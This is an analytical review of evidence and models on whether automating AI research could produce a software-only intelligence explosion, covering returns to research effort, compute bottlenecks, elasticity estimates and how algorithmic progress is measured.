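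The true r could also differ from these estimates in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Compute was growing throughout the period, so some of the gains may have come from hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They may also undervalue capability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The equation has mostly been tested in fields that grow by a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion would.

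Eth and Davidson combined evidence of this kind with their own judgment. They started from figures such as the 1.4 for computer vision and argued that improvements after pretraining might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities by about another two, which gave a range of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute every year and could look for methods that worked only at the new scale. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1, so their evidence makes an explosion plausible but hardly favors one outcome over the other. They themselves thought an explosion on fixed hardware seemed "at least decently likely".

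### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden asked how dramatic a software-only explosion would be. They supposed that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labor rises 900-fold, and the stock of compute stays the same. They then ran the model many times, with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
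|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |

In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress fit into less than one year. In about 20%, more than ten years did. A year of progress means what AI gained in a typical recent year from hardware and software together. AI went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in three such years, and from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in another three. Davidson and Houlden concluded that progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before, averaged over a year, and might be more than ten times as fast. They thought a 30-fold speedup would require a major change in how people build AI.

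The 60% figure is weaker evidence for an explosion than it may seem. In the model, software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. At the median initial speedup of 8, a company would make eight years of software progress in one year even without further acceleration. Much of the 60% therefore comes from the one-time jump when AI takes over research. Making ten years of total progress in one year requires software to improve 20 times as fast as before, on average, which at the median initial speedup can happen only if the pace keeps rising.

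The evidence for the initial jump is thin. One source was a survey in which five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. A simple economic model gave a factor of 15 for software alone. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 as a cautious median, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

They reached their median for r by adjusting the computer-vision estimate of 1.4. They doubled it to account for new capabilities, then raised it to 4 for improvements after pretraining. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to explore. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because the easier ideas would be gone by 2030, which left 1.2. Each step changed r by more than a factor of 1.2, which is all that separates the median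 from the threshold of 1. Dropping either of the upward adjustments would put the median below 1.

Davidson and Houlden also assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and compute for experiments, so more thinking can always make up for some missing experiments, however scarce they become. Skeptics dispute this. They also assumed that nobody would pause the work for safety checks or legal review. But they left out growth in compute, which would probably continue and add to the speed. They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

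### How far software could improve

The length of an explosion depends on how much better software can get on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden call the point where improvement ends the "effective limits" of software. They start from the human brain, which they estimate does about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI that can fully automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. They allow for a gap of between 100 and 1 million times.

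Davidson and Houlden then argued that human learning is far from the limit. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years. The Chinchilla experiments suggested roughly 20 tokens for each parameter, and by that rule the brain gets far too little data for a network of its size. A better balance might save a factor of more than 10,000. A person also spends only part of each day studying anything useful for AI research, often from poor explanations. Brain cells communicate slowly, and colleagues have to coordinate by talking. Davidson and Houlden guessed a factor for each such handicap and multiplied them to get between 10^4 and 10^14. They then reduced the upper figure to 10^10 in case they had counted some gains twice. Including the gap between AI and the brain gives their range of 10^6 to 10^16.

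No measured improvement comes close to this. The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 is just under 10^3. Erdil has doubted that a software-only explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". The brain suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, but it is little evidence of whether AI researchers could find out how to achieve it without building new hardware.

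The limit affects the simulation long before software reaches it. The model lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software, so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. In the median case, progress speeds up for a while and then gradually slows, though it stays much faster than today for some time.

### Running more AI researchers and automating more tasks

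In these models, research comes in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates two kinds of progress, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

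If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, and progress comes to depend on the tasks left to people. This resembles the ceiling that Lambert took from Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to run them all on the same chips. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Very rapid improvement in one can't make up for slow improvement in the other.

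Eth and Davidson began with AI that could do everything, but in Tadepalli's model people always keep some share of the work. An explosion can still happen if that share shrinks quickly enough. A skeptic who expects people to remain necessary must therefore also show that AI will take over their tasks too slowly for an explosion.

Tadepalli estimated the returns for efficiency from two growth rates. He estimated that AI needs about 2.5 times less compute each year to do the same task equally well, giving the most weight to the falling prices of open models. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second puts the returns at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

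For capability, he used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of this growth to software. He then used the spread in how long people took on 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. He estimated the returns for capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

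When Tadepalli drew values at random from the published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are too noisy to give a precise figure. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of cases. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never occurred in the slowest fifth of cases, but it occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. A company's records of how much compute its models need for the same work would therefore help settle the question more than another capability benchmark.

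The result for capability may be too optimistic. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike the loosely defined work that Lambert and Narayanan expect people to keep. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and those 15 determine the 60% figure. If Tadepalli had fitted the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the figure would have been about 30%, and the returns for capability would have fallen to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold but no longer by a comfortable margin.

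His model also counts AI's ability to choose research directions better than any human could only as a gain in efficiency, which leaves out the superhuman research taste on which the *AI 2027* scenario relies. The model also omits compute for experiments, a more serious gap for the dispute with the skeptics.

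## Can better thinking replace experiments?

If AI took over AI research, a company could do far more thinking but would have no more chips for testing its ideas. How much faster it progressed would depend on how many experiments the extra thinking could replace.

### How companies use their research compute

Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. According to documents that investors saw that September, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, an expense it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the expense was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about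 $500 million. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The split is approximate because the documents included projections for the last months of 2024.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Chips sit idle between runs and after crashes more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

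Some open projects have published how much compute they used for development and for final training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the developers of the open language models Olmo 3 used about 1.5 million chip-hours for the final runs and 6.8 million for development. Data generation brought the total to about 13.2 million. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final training of the speech model Moshi took less than 4% of the project's compute, while failed experiments took 10% and debugging runs about 4%. If flawless engineering had avoided every failed experiment and debugging run, it would have saved roughly a seventh of Moshi's compute. To save much more, the researchers would have had to learn the same things from fewer successful experiments.

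A company that follows the leaders should be able to copy what works and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI concludes that borrowing ideas hasn't removed the need to spend heavily on experiments.

All of these projects had human researchers, who are expensive and few. Their budgets show that experiments are valuable when labor is scarce. A company with ten million AI researchers might organize the work differently, and the budgets alone can't show how far it could replace experiments with thinking.

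### The ceiling on research speed

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labor, and α is the weight of compute. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is negative when σ is below 1.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson used this function to work out how fast research could go on a fixed stock of chips. Set Y, K and L to 1 today and give compute and labor equal weights of ½. If labor then grows without limit and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the labor term disappears. The pace approaches a maximum of

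(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1 and research can never go more than 2 times as fast as today. At 0.67 the exponent is 2 and the ceiling is 4 times. At 0.83 it is 5, which gives 32 times. At 1 there is no ceiling. The same function gives the pace for smaller amounts of labor:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
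|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

The choice of elasticity makes little difference if labor grows tenfold, but if AI makes labor a thousand times more abundant, the pace may double or rise more than thirtyfold, depending on the elasticity. A company's past growth in staff is therefore weak evidence of its value.

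Estimates for the rest of the economy mostly favor the skeptics. Davidson gives a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15, which implies an elasticity of about 0.45 to 0.87 and a ceiling of just under 2 to about 100. Epoch AI had earlier cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which puts the ceiling between 5 and 6. It argued that at this elasticity, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

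Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI had reached that figure, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Once research reaches its ceiling, more labor no longer helps, and new ideas keep getting harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, as averaged by Chan and colleagues, imply that each doubling of efficiency then takes about twice as long as the last. If the pace starts at 32 times today's, it falls back to today's after five doublings, when software is 32 times as efficient. If the ceiling is 6 times today's pace, it falls back after a sixfold improvement.

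Even this would be a large one-time gain. Chan and colleagues estimate that training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so a 32-fold improvement takes nearly two years at today's pace. With unlimited labor and a ceiling of 32, it would take a little over six months. Efficiency would rise by roughly the same amount each month, so its percentage growth would slow from the start. An elasticity below 1 can therefore prevent a lasting software-only explosion and still allow nearly two years of progress in about six months.

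Equal weights are also a generous assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They show that if a company spends as efficiently as possible, each input's weight at the current balance equals its share of the cost. If compute's weight is two-thirds, the ceiling drops from 32 to less than 8 at an elasticity of 0.83, and from 4 to 2.25 at 0.67.

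People who follow AI companies closely disagree about where the ceiling is, even if they don't put it in these terms. METR (2026) published a guess that the overall pace of research at Anthropic would double once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the figure at about 5, and estimated that the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would give around 8. Anthropic's statement about its Mythos model implied about 40. With equal weights, a figure of 3.5 corresponds to an elasticity above 1 and no ceiling. A figure of 5 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.74 and a ceiling of 7, and a figure of 40 to an elasticity of about 0.51 and a ceiling barely above 2.

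The conversion is rough because faster researchers aren't the same as more researchers, and overall progress also depends on new hardware. But these guesses range from no bottleneck to one that would rule out even a threefold speedup.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI research itself. They began with what a software-only explosion would require if AI could fully replace researchers while experimental compute stayed fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, r > 1. At exactly 1, labor provides only part of the research effort, so r has to be higher. With equal weights, it has to exceed 2. (Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed compute, so it can't be held against this higher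 bar.)

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, research effort can grow only up to a limit. Software progress can then keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. If that were true, even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually set off an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how companies responded to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more of whichever input becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals how easily it can substitute one for the other. The equation is

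ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/c),

where K/H is research compute per employee, w is the wage and c is the price of compute. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company raises its compute per employee by about 5%, and with an elasticity of 2.58, by about 28%.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 firm-years, each covering one company for one year. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI's records of published models. For wages, they used DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts where they could, and filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rate for the chips each company probably used.

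With raw compute as the input, the elasticity came out at 2.58. At that value, labor can replace compute easily, and there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which researchers need near-frontier experiments. The number a company can run is

E = x·K/T,

where T is the compute it uses for training and x reflects how well its researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If K equals T and a test needs full scale, the company can run one. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, it can run a thousand. In this model the elasticity came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking would bring no progress at all without more near-frontier experiments.

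The two models give opposite answers because they use different prices for research. One uses the price of a single arithmetic operation, which fell steeply compared with wages. Companies responded by using much more compute per employee, as they would if compute could replace labor. The other uses the price of a test at a given fraction of full scale, which rose because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. For example, if the price of an operation falls tenfold while the largest runs grow a hundredfold, such a test costs ten times as much. Companies then appear to be spending more on an input that is getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

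This split persisted when Whitfill and Wu changed the data or the method:

| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

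Whitfill and Wu call the results similar in every case, but the 0.89 estimate falls on the other side of the threshold. That estimate gives skeptics little support, because the ceiling at that elasticity is about 300 times today's pace. But it shows how much the answer can change when one uncertain price series changes.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. They based this ratio on reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that most of the $3 billion didn't go to final training runs, and that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research work as on those runs. If the true ratio had been nine for every company and year, the estimated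 elasticities wouldn't change, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. A ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates.

The assumption is especially damaging to the near-frontier model. If K is always a third of T, then K/T never changes, and the number of near-frontier experiments is the same every year by construction, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The model also uses training compute to explain research compute, which is assumed to be a fixed fraction of training compute. The regression therefore only tests whether headcount varied with relative prices after controlling for training compute. The model explains 98% of the variation largely because of this overlap, so the close fit is weak evidence for the model.

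Both models have other problems. The headcounts include sales and office staff, all workers count as equally able, and four companies may not be representative. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. They note that the raw-compute model has better data, but that adding training compute shouldn't have changed its result if the model had been right. They later joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed, and think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

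### How researchers could need fewer large experiments

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and doubts even one below 30. His main reason is that AI researchers can change their experiments in ways that factory workers can't change a washing machine. They could run smaller tests, design them better, stop unpromising ones early, and make every part of the code more efficient. Estimates from manufacturing may therefore exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research.

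Some evidence suggests that small tests can be enough. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the inventors of each used. Half of the innovations would have been possible even if everyone had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight modern chips. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the compute needed for these innovations rose more slowly than it would have if they had depended on near-frontier experiments.

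Barnett's catalog was compiled in hindsight and includes only ideas that worked. It doesn't show how many other small-scale ideas failed when companies tried them in large models, or how much compute it took to find out. A cap would also have kept researchers from finding the other half of the list. Still, the catalog is evidence against the extreme result of an elasticity near zero.

The benefit of choosing experiments better is harder to assess. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems can already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. A system that is right more often would waste fewer experiments. Davidson also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated the effect of making every researcher at a company as good as its best one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast with the same chips. Economic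 estimates of the elasticity measure the effect of adding more workers, so they miss gains from making workers better. But eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, and some of the best researchers' success may come from having more compute.

More efficient code also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Google DeepMind's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, found improvements that shortened the training of a language model by 1%. That saving is small, but if better algorithms made training twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Davidson argues that this "completely pulls the rug out" from under the skeptics, because the input they treat as fixed would grow throughout the explosion.

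Whitfill and Wu's model shows how much this could matter. Suppose better software multiplies the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments by the same factor, A. Their function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Effort therefore grows in proportion to A, however poorly one input replaces the other, and the condition for an explosion no longer depends on the elasticity and is again r > 1.

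This argument works only if the useful size of an experiment stays the same. If researchers have to test ideas near the frontier, better algorithms don't increase the number of tests, because the company also uses them to train a more capable frontier model. Research compute and training compute both become more effective, so the ratio K/T doesn't change. A company could avoid this for a while by not making its largest models more capable. Each efficiency gain would then let it run more tests at the existing level, and more AI researchers at a lower cost. Later, the company could use what it had learned to train a much better model, though it would still have to test whether its new methods worked at that scale.

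Some improvements, such as better software for letting a model use tools, need few large experiments. Davidson thinks an explosion needs only one workable route, so the company would concentrate on whichever route used compute best. He also points out that elasticities tend to be higher over long periods, because producers find new methods that suit the inputs they have. This can take decades in human industries, but he suggests that AI researchers who think very quickly might reorganize their work within days or weeks. That is speculative, particularly since they might need experiments to discover which new way of working was better.

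Chan and colleagues offer another argument against a low ceiling. They write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so a large increase in research labor could plausibly speed it up. The premise is reasonable, but it also holds when substitution is difficult and extra labor brings little benefit. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labor to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while multiplying labor by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster.

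### Should a hard limit already have appeared?

A low elasticity also has to fit the historical record. Training compute has grown at least a millionfold per decade since 2010, while the number of researchers has grown far less. The production function treats both inputs alike, so a shortage of researchers should limit progress as much as a shortage of compute.

Suppose compute per researcher has risen 10,000-fold since the early 2010s, and compute and researchers are in balance today. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7, compute must have been so scarce in the early 2010s that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. Yet companies were already competing for AI researchers. If the two inputs were instead in balance in the early 2010s, more compute should be almost worthless now, yet companies spend billions of dollars on it. A shift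 this large should have exposed a hard limit, but nobody seems to have hit one.

Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple model, and it made him more confident that the elasticity for raw compute is above 0.83. But he thought it was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Companies have needed more compute just to run the same number of these experiments, and he guessed that the number had fallen slightly over the past decade. Research labor had grown perhaps a hundredfold, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. At an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold rise in labor relative to experiments would reduce the benefit of doubling the workforce from 38% to 18%. Researchers would be short of compute but hiring more of them would still help, which Davidson thought was roughly realistic.

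The concession weakens one of his earlier replies. He had argued that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should have slowed over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. But the number of experiments each leading company could run may matter more than the world's total chip supply. If the cost of a company's largest run rises from $1 million to $100 million and its research budget also rises a hundredfold, it can run as many tests at a thousandth of full scale as before. We would then expect steady progress whether or not such tests are essential.

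Davidson considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely, and expects compute to become a serious constraint only late in an explosion. He thinks the exact value within this range matters little while AI labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. This understates the difference at the upper end, where a thousand times the labor would make progress about 10 times as fast as today at an elasticity of 0.83, and 32 times as fast at 1. He puts the probability of a software-only explosion at 10–40%, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. This is a demanding standard, so a person could reject his forecast and still expect AI to speed up research severalfold.

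### Trials with randomly assigned compute

More analysis of company accounts is unlikely to settle the matter, because labor, compute and model size have all grown together. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have instead called for experiments that give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much useful innovation each group produces. They also suggest testing whether methods that succeed in small training runs keep working in larger ones, and separating the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better data. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to estimate the elasticity.

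Cunningham and colleagues describe three versions at different costs. In the most expensive, an AI company would assign random amounts of labor and experimental compute to its research teams. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of the human researchers. The cheapest would be a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

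The survey would be quick, but its answers would be hard to use. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1. Few managers could tell those apart, although an elasticity of 0.5 limits the speedup to 2-fold and an elasticity of 1 sets no limit. A trial with AI agents could multiply labor by a hundred, which would make the predicted speedups 2-fold and 10-fold. Even crude methods could measure that difference. Such a trial could also vary how capable the agents are, and the effect of capability is hard to learn from data on human staff.

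Some of the tools needed to test this exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an AI agent tries to improve a model on a fixed budget. The agent pays to generate data and to train and evaluate candidate models, and it can check its balance at any time. When the money runs out, the environment stops any training run still in progress. An experimenter can measure how the agent's results depend on compute by changing only the budget. Repeating the test at each budget with more or better agents would show how far additional thinking makes up for missing experiments.

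A trial of this kind measures how well thinking can replace experiments only at the scale where the trial is run. Agents that can skip many experiments on small models may still need large experiments to discover what works at the frontier. Testing that directly would require giving several competing teams near-frontier amounts of compute. Only a few companies could provide that much, and they would have to divert it from their own research.

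## Do algorithmic gains depend on growing compute?

A company that needs very few experiments could still find that its best ideas help only in training runs larger than it can run. If most past improvements were of this kind, better methods would become scarce once the stock of chips stopped growing, however many AI researchers were looking for them. Efficiency has risen severalfold a year for more than a decade, but it is unclear how much this counts against the worry, because training runs grew over the same years and the usual measurements can't easily distinguish a better method from an old method used with more compute.

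### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from the part of a capability gain that added compute doesn't explain. They use a scaling law to work out how much a model would improve with more compute and unchanged methods. If a newer model does better than that, they credit the difference to its methods. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists measure technological progress the same way, as the growth in output that remains after they account for the other inputs. In both cases, any error in accounting for the inputs also ends up in the estimate of progress.

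Davidson illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Based on its scaling curve for the 2025 methods, the company estimates that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10^26 operations. Algorithmic efficiency has therefore risen by a factor of 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this one.

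Anson Ho of Epoch AI has led three of the best-known published estimates, and each was higher than the last. For *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of models and found that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 3 times a year. That estimate covers only pretraining and is now dated. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the gain at about 6 times a year. The paper underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its method, described in Epoch AI's *Capabilities index*, compares the capability of frontier models with the compute that went into them and estimates how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. In February 2026, Ho estimated in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that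 the gain was about 10 times a year for the whole process of making a model.

These figures measure different things. The first measures how well a model predicts text and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become a large part of training. Some of the increase may also be real. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

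### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. The figures below come from the revised paper.

The researchers first ran ablation experiments on a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They put back one older component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range. A better rule for adjusting the weights gave a factor of 1.67, and a better way of representing the order of the tokens gave 1.44. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17. Changing how the size of the weight adjustments varies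 during training made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures, including the gain from adopting the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together brought only a 7.9-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Similarly, swapping one old component at a time back into a modern model can overstate how much each new component contributed.

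They then included other papers' estimates for improvements that are hard to test in small models: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, about 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This raised the total to about 76-fold, but Ho's figure was still 290 times as large.

Scaling experiments accounted for most of the gap. Before transformers appeared in 2017, researchers often built language models as LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed memory of it. A transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of both types, the largest with 20 to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each:

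L − 1.9 = a · T^(−α)

Here L is the loss, T is training compute, and a is a constant. The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. For every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, the LSTM's compute must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to keep their losses equal. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its scale.

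An older transformer without most of the later improvements had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to a modern transformer's. Those improvements therefore help about as much at every scale.

The second scale-dependent gain came from the Chinchilla rule, which calls for smaller models and more data than the 2020 scaling law recommended. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute a developer would use by following the older rule. They found that it would take almost no extra compute at the scale of 2017, 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of 2023, and more than 40 times as much at 10^25 operations. It isn't clear how many developers followed the older rule. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the switch as the correction of a mistake, so a developer can't get the same gain again.

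Combining these results shows how much the value of the same methods depends on scale:

| Change | Gain at the scale of 2017 | Gain at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers in place of LSTMs | About 77 times | 352 times |
| Compute-optimal training | Almost none | 3.7 times |
| Changes worth the same at every scale | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 200 times | 3,360 times |

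The 2023 scale is 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was typical of notable models that year but far below the largest runs. Measured logarithmically, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain, and transformers alone account for 72%. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure. Better data may explain some of the difference, and so may inventions that the study left out.

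At 10^16 operations, all these methods together bring only about a 20-fold gain, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in computer chips over a decade under Moore's law. Cunningham and colleagues summarize an earlier version of the results as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. The revised total is about 2.1 times a year.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

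The final experiments took three days on eight processors, and the 2023 figures apply to training runs with tens of thousands of times more compute than the largest experiment. Small errors in the exponents therefore have a large effect on the estimated gain. Even with the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction could put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain.

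Another problem is that engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with compute, which would shrink the transformer's advantage at large scale. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is much better supported than any particular figure for 2023. According to the forum comment *Fwiw it’s unclear to me whether epoch’s methodology would make this mistake*, Ho mostly endorses the study, including its point about how his method handles scale-dependent gains.

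The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens as compute grows. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison progress is zero. A steady trend in "algorithmic progress" can therefore continue for years without any new algorithms, as long as compute keeps growing.

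### What happens if compute stops growing?

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show what is at stake. The conventional one is

C = A × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is an extreme case of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T.

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller, so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose both A and T start at 100, in arbitrary units. AI researchers then improve A to 10,000 while the stock of chips stays fixed, and later the company gets ten times as much compute:

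| Stage | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| Start: A = 100, T = 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Better algorithms: A = 10,000, T = 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| More compute: A = 10,000, T = 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

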